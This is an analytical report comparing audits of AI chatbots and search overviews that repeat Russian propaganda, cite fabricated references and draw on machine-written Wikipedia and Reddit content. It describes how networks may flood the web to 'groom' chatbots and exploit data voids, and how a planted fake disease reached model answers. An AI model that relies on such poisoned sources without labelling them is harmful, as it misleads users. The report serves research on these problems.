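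Alyukov and colleagues got a much lower figure seven weeks later. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions, eight times each, from Britain and Switzerland. Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's audit, but only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) confirmed a false claim.

The wording probably explains much of the difference. One of NewsGuard's prompts was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots repeated the story as fact. Zelensky hadn't banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, which was never available in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and told the chatbots to begin with yes or no. Asking why he banned it presupposes the ban, which can lead a chatbot to accept it. People do ask leading questions, so NewsGuard had a reason to include them. But its rate averages over three kinds of prompt, and how well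 that average reflects real use depends on how often users ask each kind, which outsiders don't know.

NewsGuard's report may also have changed the result of the later test. It had identified these claims as false and attracted wide coverage, so by late April a chatbot searching for the Truth Social story could have found the refutation.

Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of counting answers as misinformation even when the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. This is only partly fair, because NewsGuard's rules put refutations in a separate category. They do, however, count an answer as misinformation if it repeats the claim with only a caveat urging caution.

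The highest rate comes from an audit by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), where that kind of scoring decision matters even more. GDI deliberately chose data voids, here meaning claims that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream news outlets barely mention. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. But GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the answer went on to cast doubt on it.

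One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says this never happened. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation, as a careful journalist might have done. In one of its answers, Mistral said that Russia had taken the village.

When they repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true 28% of the time and Mistral 48%. That is about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's, still far above the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found. Mistral's eight answers to the Volnoye question ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as fact. If GDI asked every question eight times, its 128 answers per model cover only 16 questions.

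The failure rate in the Demos study of the Foundation to Battle Injustice also depends on what counts as a failure. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of the group's articles and tested five models on them in English, French and German, collecting 3,000 answers. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6% of the answers endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without warning the user about the source, and 52% rejected the claims in some way. Counting the answers without a warning as failures would raise the rate from 16.6% to 47.5%.

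In one of the more serious failures, GPT-4.1 Mini was asked whether Ukraine was processing human bodies into meat and cited one of the group's articles as supporting evidence. OpenAI replied that it had since retired the model, which had been available only to developers and not in ChatGPT. Mistral similarly distinguished the raw model in the test from its finished assistant. Both replies are fair, and they mean the study is a poor guide to what most people see. They are less reassuring about products that other companies build on such models.

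By far the largest audit, Greene and Shapiro's *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), found lower rates. They used software to generate 6,000 questions from documented Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, then put them to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of answers to the questions about propaganda agreed with the Kremlin's narrative, and the rate was lower for the ordinary questions. Answers that did present the Kremlin's view of events included doubts about it more than half the time. The paper's final version appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in December 2026, and the researchers summarise it in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*

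Greene and Shapiro say earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because their samples were too small. A small sample makes a result less certain but doesn't by itself make it too high. Their other criticism, that earlier researchers chose questions in opaque ways, better explains why the earlier rates were consistently higher than Greene and Shapiro's.

Their low average is also compatible with high error rates on a few subjects. Suppose a model endorses the false claim a third of the time when a question falls in a data void, and 3% of the time otherwise. If one question in twenty falls in a data void, the overall rate would be about 4.5%, but someone asking about Volnoye would still face a one-in-three risk.

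### Citing propaganda without repeating it

In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, chatbots sometimes cited a propaganda site while rejecting its claims, and sometimes repeated a claim while citing something else. Gemini confirmed false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, but never linked to Pravda. Of the 34 answers that did link to Pravda, 28 came from Copilot. Only four of the 34 used a Pravda link to support a false claim. About a third of the other 30 presented Pravda as one side of a set of "conflicting reports", which makes the network seem more credible than it is, and only one called a Pravda site a source of disinformation.

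Researchers who count citations of all Russian state sources find that chatbots cite the openly official ones much more often than Pravda. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. ISD asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 15 questions about the war in five languages. About 18% of the 300 answers cited Russian state media or sites tied to Russian intelligence or influence operations, and only two links led to Pravda.

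The phrasing of the question mattered here too. Neutral questions, such as whether Ukraine was having trouble recruiting soldiers, led to such citations 11% of the time, compared with 18% for slanted questions and 24% for those that demanded evidence for a fixed view. Users should expect some of this, since a person who asks for the Russian case will get Russian sources.

Citing state media doesn't make an answer false. TASS is a good source for what the Russian defence ministry has announced, as long as the reader knows who owns TASS. Within the EU, an accurate answer can still raise a legal question, because the EU blocked RT and Sputnik after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026), Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots give users access to content from sanctioned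 outlets. Blocking the outlets' own addresses would not be enough, because ChatGPT cited, in three languages, an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted.

The language of the question makes the largest difference. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews. They work for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a military research body in Riga. When the question was in Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. For questions in Russian about Sweden's 2026 election, the figure was 20.9%. ISD had found little difference between the languages it tested, which were English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, but not Russian.

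The Latvian answers were generally factual, but the assistants rarely identified these sources as state-affiliated. A Russian-speaking voter could get the correct election date along with a list of unlabeled links to Russian state media.

### Why the results range from 5% to 71%

The table puts the audits side by side.

| Audit | Questions about | Answers | What counted as a hit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
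| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, some in leading or hostile wording | 450 | Repeating the claim, even with a mild caveat | 33.6% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions, mostly on obscure claims | 416 | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| ISD, October 2025 | The war in Ukraine, in neutral to hostile wording | 300 | Citing a Russian state source | 18% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims from one sanctioned group | 3,000 | Endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |
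| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | Repeating the claim, even with a rebuttal | 70–71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | The Latvian election | 18,263 | Citing a hostile-state source | 4.0–34.6%, by language |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Kremlin narratives and ordinary news | Nearly 90,000 | Agreeing with the Kremlin's narrative | Under 10% |

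How often a study finds propaganda in chatbots' answers depends mostly on which questions it uses and what it counts as a hit. GDI used the hardest questions and counted rebuttals as hits. Alyukov and colleagues also asked mostly about obscure claims, but they counted only answers that confirmed them.

The results also depend on the model, though no model is best on every measure. Greene and Shapiro found that Gemini did not cite Kremlin-linked sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's view, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it. The highest rate comes from one of the most recent audits, even though newer models should be better at spotting propaganda. None of these studies repeated the same questions over a long period, so they can't show whether the problem is growing.

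NewsGuard's own audits are the closest thing to a repeated test. In the first, in July 2024, ten chatbots repeated claims from another Russian operation 31.75% of the time, according to Lawfare. The chatbots did not identify sites such as the "Boston Times" as Russian propaganda outlets posing as local newspapers. The rate was nearly the same in March 2025, but the claims were different, so the two figures are weak evidence about any trend.

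### Grooming, data voids or the choice of sources

Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids, rather than grooming, explain the Pravda citations they found. All 34 answers with Pravda links came from narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The three questions on well-covered subjects, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced no Pravda links. The researchers add that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure claims, whereas Pravda copies whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish.

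The argument is good evidence that Pravda's effect is limited, but weaker evidence about its purpose. Even a network that flooded the web to influence chatbots (grooming) would get most of its citations where it had the least competition (a data void). The narrow questions also closely matched Pravda's own stories, so the test can't separate the effect of that match from the effect of having few good pages. The researchers used only 13 different questions, though they asked them repeatedly.

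Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the Latvian results to the way the assistants retrieve and select sources. The covert Pravda network contributed little, accounting for only 1% of the hostile-state citations. Data voids can't be the main cause, because hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. The researchers also found no increase in these citations before the election, which counts against a campaign timed for the vote but not against one that runs all year.

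Part of the reason may be that state media is often easier to access. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the American think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), points out that leading newspapers in democracies usually have paywalls or block AI crawlers, while state media from Russia, China, Turkey and Qatar is open to everyone. Paywalls alone wouldn't explain why answers were so much worse in Russian than in English. But an assistant that searches mainly in the language of the question will find many more Russian state outlets when asked in Russian.

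On this evidence, data voids best explain the occasional Pravda link, and source selection best explains the far more common citations of official state media. Deliberate grooming is plausible, but nobody has shown that it accounts for much of what chatbots say about Russia. The Foundation to Battle Injustice is the strongest reason to take grooming seriously. Miller counted 437 different links to its material across a group of sites that reinforced one another, which made one source look like many. But the researchers took their questions from the foundation's own stories, so the results show how models respond to its claims, not how often ordinary users encounter them.

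The explanations call for different remedies. If grooming were the main problem, companies could track the networks and block their sites. NewsGuard doubts that this would be enough, because Pravda keeps adding new web addresses and the outlets it copies would still be available. When GDI tested an exclusion list, nearly all of the listed sites disappeared from Claude's search results, but the rate at which Claude agreed with the claims did not clearly change.

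The remedy for data voids is more reliable pages, or more caution when there are none. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines attach warnings to such queries and pass those warnings on to chatbots. They also suggest that search engines work with news organisations to fill gaps before propagandists do. But journalists can't refute every invented capture of a village in advance. For Volnoye, the most useful thing a chatbot could do was tell the user that every report of the capture came from one side, as Claude did.

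More journalism would help Russian-speaking voters in Latvia less, because good coverage of those topics already exists. The assistants would have to choose different sources from those available and label government-owned ones. They could also search in Latvian and English when someone asks in Russian, and translate what they find.

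## Are encyclopedias, forums and research papers being polluted too?

Yes, and the best-documented damage is to their citations. Research papers increasingly cite studies that don't exist, and machine-written Wikipedia articles often cite real sources for claims that don't appear in them.

An error in one of these places can do more harm than the same error on a junk site. Search engines tend to favour well-linked sites such as Wikipedia. A company that limits its AI system to reputable domains will exclude content farms but probably keep the medical archive PubMed Central. Models often ignore who published a document, so they may not provide a second check. Wikipedia is also a standard source of training data (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024, *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*), so a mistake there can end up in a model's weights.

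### A disease that doesn't exist

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, an eyelid condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. She wanted to show her students how information gets into language models, as she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Her team wrote two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review) about the disease, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

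The second preprint, *Bixonimania*, by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), is full of jokes. The lead author is fictional, and his name roughly means "lying loser". The participants are "made-up individuals", and the money came from the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery". The paper also contains errors that a specialist would notice. Its "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which run from green to red. The paper also reports results for skin types Q and Z on a scale that has only types I to VI. Three of its nine references have the invented disease in their titles.

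In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. KevinMD's *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* (2026) dates Copilot's answer to 13 April. If that date is right, Copilot had only the blog posts to go on, because the first preprint didn't appear until 26 April and the second until 6 May.

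Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around training data, but retrieval better explains the earliest answers. The first blog post went up in mid-March, which left about four weeks for a developer to collect it, train a model on it and release the model. Copilot searches the web and could have found the post much sooner, since the invented name was a data void. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

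The disease then appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. In November 2024, *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes. One sentence, with a reference, calls bixonimania an "emerging" form of the condition, though the study's results don't depend on it. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots treat the disease as better established. This is plausible, but she doesn't compare their answers from before and after the citation.

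*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, although its authors disagreed. The preprint server withdrew the second preprint on 10 April, three days after *Nature* had described the experiment. Several AI systems have since begun to answer correctly. News coverage may have contributed more to this than the retraction, because a search for the disease now returns many articles explaining that it is a hoax.

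The wording of a correction affects whether a retriever can find it. The title on the preprint's page now begins "Withdrawn: Bixonimania", and a short statement has replaced the text, so a search for the disease should find the correction. The journal's notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), mentions "a fictitious disease" but never names it, so a word-matching search for bixonimania would miss the notice and find the original article. Publishers normally mark a retracted article, but the mark helps only if the system passes it to the model along with the false sentence.

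### Invented references

*GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* (Haider, Söderström and colleagues, 2024) describes papers, apparently produced with ChatGPT, that Google Scholar listed next to reputable research. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Junk Science Research a Growing Problem, Experts Say* reports that there were 139. Most were working papers or came from journals outside the main indexes, so a system could have avoided many of them by using only established journals.

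A machine-written style is no longer much of a warning sign in a research paper, and an invented reference is a better sign that nobody checked the text. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers from the end of 2025 showed signs of a language model's help.

Topaz's group also audited 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central for *The Lancet*. They found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says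 analysis* (2026).

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate far higher numbers. They tried to match 111 million references to known titles. Some references had always failed to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the increase in failures since language models came into wide use.

| Collection | Invented references, August 2025 (share of all references) |
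|---|---|
| SSRN (social science and law preprints) | 1.91% |
| arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing preprints) | 0.39% |
| PubMed Central (biomedical articles) | 0.27% |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 146,932 invented references across the four collections in 2025. They estimate 8,140 in PubMed Central in August alone, twice as many as the *Lancet* audit found in three years of papers. The audit probably missed most of the fakes. It excluded references without a PubMed identifier and didn't estimate how many fakes it missed, as Practical Neurology points out. Zhao and colleagues' method should come closer to the total, but it can't identify individual fakes and may count some real papers whose titles a model garbled.

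Avoiding a few bad papers or journals wouldn't solve the problem. In most of the affected papers, only a small proportion of the references are invented. In PubMed Central, the most influential tenth of journals had fewer invented references than the rest and the least influential tenth had more, but there was no consistent trend in between. Experts in AI make the same mistake. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 100 invented or corrupted references in 53 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's most prestigious.

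Existing checks catch few of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those in papers submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, whose job doesn't include auditing reference lists. When bioRxiv preprints with invented references later appeared in journals, 85.3% of those references remained. ArXiv has begun to penalise AI-related errors, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. Restricting review papers would probably not be enough. A larger share of them are machine-written, but *LLM-Generated or Human-Written* (2026) found a much larger number of machine-written papers among non-review papers in every field it covered.

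An invented reference has no document to retrieve, so it can't mislead a grounded system the way the salt page could. But a model that reads the citing paper may present the claim attached to the reference, true or false, as the finding of a published study. Checking references is also getting harder. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these that match no real publication. A program that checks only whether Google Scholar lists a title would accept them. The researchers' own method counted a reference as genuine if several papers had cited the same title, so it would have missed fakes that had already spread.

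Zhao and colleagues warn that future models will learn these fakes from the papers they train on, but there is little sign of this yet. Topaz and colleagues took 50 passages in which published papers had cited invented studies, removed the references and asked 26 models to supply them. The models almost never reproduced the published fakes. They made up new ones instead, and even the five models released in 2026 did so in 35.3% of all their answers. But the models had no web search, so the test doesn't show what a system that answers from search results does when its search returns a fake entry.

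### Wikipedia and Grokipedia

Brooks and colleagues ran two detectors on 2,909 English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024. They adjusted each detector to flag about 1% of articles from before March 2022. GPTZero then flagged 5.36% of the new articles, or about 4.4% after subtracting the expected errors. The two detectors both flagged only 45 articles (1.5%), which is a firmer minimum because they never both flagged an older article. Both figures are more than two years old and cover only new articles, which are a small part of the encyclopedia.

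The flagged articles had about two-thirds as many footnotes per sentence as new articles in general. Of the 45 that both detectors flagged, eight advertised a business or other organisation and eight promoted a political viewpoint. Others were well organised and well sourced, apparently because someone who knew the subject had used a model as a writing aid.

Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) describes a problem that is harder to see, in which articles cite real, seemingly relevant sources that don't contain the information attributed to them. The organisation, whose programmes bring in about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia, ran 3,078 articles through the AI-text detector Pangram, which flagged 178. About half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month checking the flagged articles and found that more than two-thirds failed verification in this way.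 In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed.

Such a sentence may still be true. But its footnote leads to a real source on the right subject, so readers will find the problem only if they read that source. A program that only checks whether references exist would pass all of these sentences. If a grounded system cites the article, its users have to open the article and then read its source to discover that the claim has no support.

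Wikipedia depends mostly on volunteers to catch such errors. New editors may need approval from a more experienced editor before they can publish an article, according to *Machines in the Margins* (2025). *WETBench* (2025) notes that the community discourages asking a model to write a whole article. Most of the 45 articles that Brooks and colleagues examined already carried warnings, for example about missing sources. Moderators deleted several, including one that described a British estate then for sale and listed a reference labelled "fictional".

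Editors can also act against people who keep adding bad text. Translators working with OKA, a group that uses AI to translate Wikipedia articles, introduced errors into some articles. Under the resulting rule, a translator who receives four warnings in six months for claims that fail verification faces a block, according to 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles*. Wiki Education was gentler with its own participants. According to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), it automatically emails anyone whose text Pangram flags, but treats the flag as a reason to check the text, not as proof.

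Among Wikipedia's smaller editions, software generated more than half of the articles in Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese, and one user added over a million automated articles to the Egyptian Arabic edition. Bots were creating articles from sources such as US census results long before modern language models, so this text isn't necessarily wrong. But volunteers can't read a million articles individually. Translation adds to the problem, because deleting a bad English article doesn't delete its existing translations.

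Grokipedia is an encyclopedia written by the AI model Grok, and 404 Media blames its errors on its lack of human editors. A chatbot that cites Grokipedia is repeating another model's unchecked text, but readers may assume that an encyclopedia has editors. A retrieval system set to trust all encyclopedias would also treat Grokipedia as if it had been edited.

### Reddit

AI systems often cite Reddit, so a comment planted in a popular thread can reach many answers. In 2024, machine-written comments seemed rare, at least in the political forums that Brooks and colleagues sampled. The detector GPTZero gave fewer than 1% of 3,000 long comments a score above 0.5, though the researchers note that moderators may have removed machine-written comments or the detector may have missed them. *Machines in the Crowd* (2025) cites an estimate that about 40% of articles on Medium and Quora were AI-generated.

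A low share of machine-written posts doesn't rule out paid posting, because a person can write a short restaurant recommendation in a minute and a detector would correctly classify it as human. Reddit's restrictions on new accounts make paid posting harder, but a marketing firm can get around them by using established accounts, as the vendor in the $14 purchase did on other platforms.

Reddit users correct errors mainly by downvoting a comment or replying to it. This can happen within minutes, but it leaves the original text unchanged. A retrieval system that cuts pages short may miss a reply that identifies a recommendation as an advertisement, and one that caches pages may keep citing a comment after a moderator has deleted it.

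### Is human review enough?

Human review makes these sources a good place for an AI system to start, but any single paper, article or comment still needs checking. If a research agent reads 50 biomedical papers from early 2026, there is a 17% chance that at least one contains an invented reference, at the *Lancet* audit's rate of one paper in 277. If the true share is 2% of papers, the smallest increase that Zhao and colleagues found in any of their four collections, the chance is 64%. Most of those papers' claims would still be sound, and a system that compares several papers would often avoid the bad one. The risk is greater for a narrow question that only one paper addresses.

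Corrections can also take a long time:

| Item | Published | Correction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second bixonimania preprint | 6 May 2024 | Withdrawn 10 April 2026 | 23 months |
| *Cureus* article that mentions bixonimania | 27 November 2024 | Retracted 30 March 2026 | 16 months |
| Machine-written Wikipedia article on a 1920 Albanian uprising | 21 August 2024 | Deleted by October 2024 | 10 weeks at most |

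These are only three cases, but other evidence suggests that journals act slowly unless someone embarrasses them. At the time of the *Lancet* audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers with invented references. By contrast, in August 2025 the journal *Medicine* retracted a dubious case report, about a man whose heart was supposedly in his abdomen, one week after Retraction Watch (2025) wrote about it. The same day, it retracted five other papers that shared authors with the report. But reporters can't write about thousands of papers a year.

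The main constraint is how much checking people can do. Wiki Education's staff spent far more time cleaning up the flagged articles than the editors had probably spent creating them, and journals face the same imbalance. Some reviewers now save time by using the same tools as the writers. *Machines in the Crowd* cites an estimate that language models may have produced 6% to 17% of the peer reviews for leading machine-learning conferences.

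Errors are easier to correct on Wikipedia than in journals, because anyone who notices one can fix it at once, whereas only the journal can retract an article. A system that fetches the live Wikipedia page gets the corrected text, but one that relies on a stored copy will keep repeating the error until its operator updates the copy.

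## Are answers drawn from the web becoming less reliable?

Answers drawn from the web are probably not becoming less accurate. Researchers tested Google's AI Overviews and four popular chatbots twice and found better answers the second time. But the links under Google's answers supported them less well than before. In a third series of tests, on false news claims, the answers got worse or better depending on how refusals to answer are counted. None of these tests shows how good the answers would have been on a cleaner web.

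### Google's AI Overviews

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to test AI Overviews on SimpleQA, a public set of just over 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. Oumi ran the questions through Google in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. But among the correct answers, the share that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%, so the share of all overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%.

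Part of that fall may come from how Oumi measured support. An overview was correct if it answered the question, but fully supported only if its links backed every statement. Longer overviews fail this test more often even if the model is no less careful. For example, if 5% of statements lack support, an overview with ten statements is fully supported about 60% of the time, and one with fifteen about 46%. Oumi also checked overviews against the passages that Google's links highlight, not the whole page. This probably made support look worse in both rounds, but it explains the fall only if Gemini 3 relied more on the rest of the page.

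Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, that one AI model was grading another, and that the questions don't resemble real searches. The last complaint matters most for the 91% figure, because SimpleQA includes only questions that an earlier OpenAI model had gotten wrong, so ordinary searches should produce fewer errors. Maarten Sap, a language-technology researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called this complaint "somewhat valid", as Ortiz reports in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*. The objections matter less for the comparison over time, because Oumi used the same test in both rounds. A bigger worry for the trend is that SimpleQA is public, so Gemini 3 may have learned some of the answers in training or found them on pages that discuss the test.

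Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used real searches, but over a single period. They ran 55,393 trending American queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and 7,583 of these produced an overview. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the text of the cited pages. It classified 11.0% of the claims as unsupported, which the press reported as "one in nine". The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with one another about 1.4%.

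The true rate could be about half as high. The researchers didn't collect the text of cited videos and social media posts. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, about 5.3% of claims would remain unsupported. Some weather forecasts also failed the check because the cited page had changed by the time the researchers saved it.

The share of claims that were unsupported was low, but overviews contained about 13 claims on average, so about 58% had at least one unsupported claim. Oumi found a share three times as high, at 33%, probably because it used harder questions and checked claims against less text.

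In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Google responded to the one-in-nine figure by saying that overviews sometimes combine several pages and can draw on additional searches. Combining pages doesn't explain the result, because Xu and colleagues compared each claim with all the cited pages. Additional searches might explain some of it, but readers can't check pages that Google used without citing.

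The cited sites looked fairly credible. They averaged 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1 based on ratings of news sites by experts and the public, compared with 0.65 for the ordinary results on the same page. Social media and similar platforms supplied 14% of the citations and 41% of the ordinary results. Nearly 30% of the cited sites didn't appear in the first page of results, and those scored slightly higher than the rest. This is consistent with the earlier finding that machine-written pages are more common among citations from outside the top results, because the scale measures a site's reputation, not how a particular page was written. The scale covers only 60% of the citations.

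Grossman, Liu and colleagues, in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, reached a less favourable conclusion with data from December 2025. AI Overviews were less likely than ordinary search to use popular, educational or government sites, and they relied on less credible sources for sensitive questions. The two studies do not establish that Google's sources improved over the winter, because their queries were very different. Overviews appeared for 94% of the political queries in the December study but only 7.5% of those in the spring study, which used trending queries.

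### Chatbots and the news

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. For the EBU's report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters graded 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45% of them. The most common problem was poor sourcing (31%), such as a link that didn't support the claim, followed by inaccuracy (20%). Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other chatbot.

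The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so the answers it collected in the two rounds can be compared. The share with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237, more than chance would easily explain. The share with inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. The improvement may be larger than it looks, because the BBC used paid versions of three of the chatbots in the first round and free versions in the second, and the chatbots refused 13 questions in the first round but only one in the second.

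The graders worked for broadcasters that want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. This could have made them grade strictly, but it is less likely to have affected the difference between the rounds. The EBU was still quoting the 2025 results in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), which suggests it had no newer round to report.

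### When a refusal becomes a wrong answer

NewsGuard has regularly tested leading chatbots on ten false claims then circulating in the news, using the same three kinds of prompt as in its Pravda audit. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated such claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, as they gained web search. The table also includes results from June 2025, when NewsGuard collected 330 answers.

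| | August 2024 | June 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 28% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 12% | 0% |
| Refuted the claim | 51% | 60% | 65% |
| Repeated the claim, as a share of answers given | 26% | 32% | 35% |

The chatbots became more likely to mislead people and also more likely to correct them. Whether that is progress depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer. A refusal in 2024 was harmless for someone who would otherwise have found a good newspaper report, but it was a missed chance to correct the rumour for someone who would have believed it anyway.

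The end of refusals could account for the whole increase in repeated false claims. If the chatbots did as well in 2025 as in 2024 on the questions they were already answering, the overall rate would still rise from 18% to 35% if they got 55% of the previously refused questions wrong. That is plausible, because the questions they used to refuse probably included the newest claims, about which reliable reporting was scarcest. NewsGuard blames a "polluted online information ecosystem", but the same figures would appear if the web had been just as polluted in 2024 and the chatbots had not been searching it.

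Refusals can also distort comparisons between chatbots. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer.

Chatbots repeated false claims in just over 28% of answers in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The rate was lower than in August 2025, but this is an improvement only if chatbots had not gone back to refusing to answer, and it may be due to chance in the choice of claims. Each audit uses ten new claims, and some falsehoods are much harder to spot than others. If the rates for individual claims typically differ from the average by 15 percentage points, the results of two audits will typically differ by about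 7 points even when the chatbots haven't changed. Figures for a single chatbot are even less reliable because they are based on fewer answers. The Decoder reports that Mistral's rate was 36.67% in both August audits, or 11 of 30 answers each time.

The repeated tests give these trends:

| Test | Period | Measure | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi | October 2025 to February 2026 | Correct AI Overviews | 85% to 91% | Better |
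| Oumi | October 2025 to February 2026 | Correct answers that the links fully support | 63% to 44% | Worse |
| EBU, BBC answers only | December 2024 to mid-2025 | Answers with a significant problem | 51% to 37% | Better |
| EBU, BBC answers only | December 2024 to mid-2025 | Answers with a significant inaccuracy | 31% to 25% | Unclear |
| NewsGuard | August 2024 to August 2025 | False claims repeated | 18% to 35% | Worse |
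| NewsGuard | August 2024 to August 2025 | False claims refuted | 51% to 65% | Better |
| NewsGuard | August 2025 to January 2026 | False claims repeated | 35% to 28% | Unclear |

A single audit, however large, can't show whether answers are becoming less reliable. This applies to the study by Xu and colleagues and to a May 2026 test in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). None of the trends in the table extends past February 2026, but the machine-written share of the web kept rising until at least August.

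### Bad sources and bad reading

A wrong answer can come from a false page or from a true page that the model misread. To tell which, a checker has to find out whether the claim is true and whether the cited page contains it. If a false claim appears on the cited page, the error came from the page. If it doesn't, the model probably misread the page or made the claim up, though it may have taken it from a false page that it didn't cite.

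Tests of citation support measure whether an answer matches its sources, but not whether those sources are correct. If an overview repeated the salt page's advice, Xu and colleagues' method would count every claim as supported. Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.045) between the credibility of an overview's sources and the share of its claims that those sources supported. They reasonably conclude that better sources alone wouldn't fix unsupported claims, but better sources would still make the supported claims more likely to be true.

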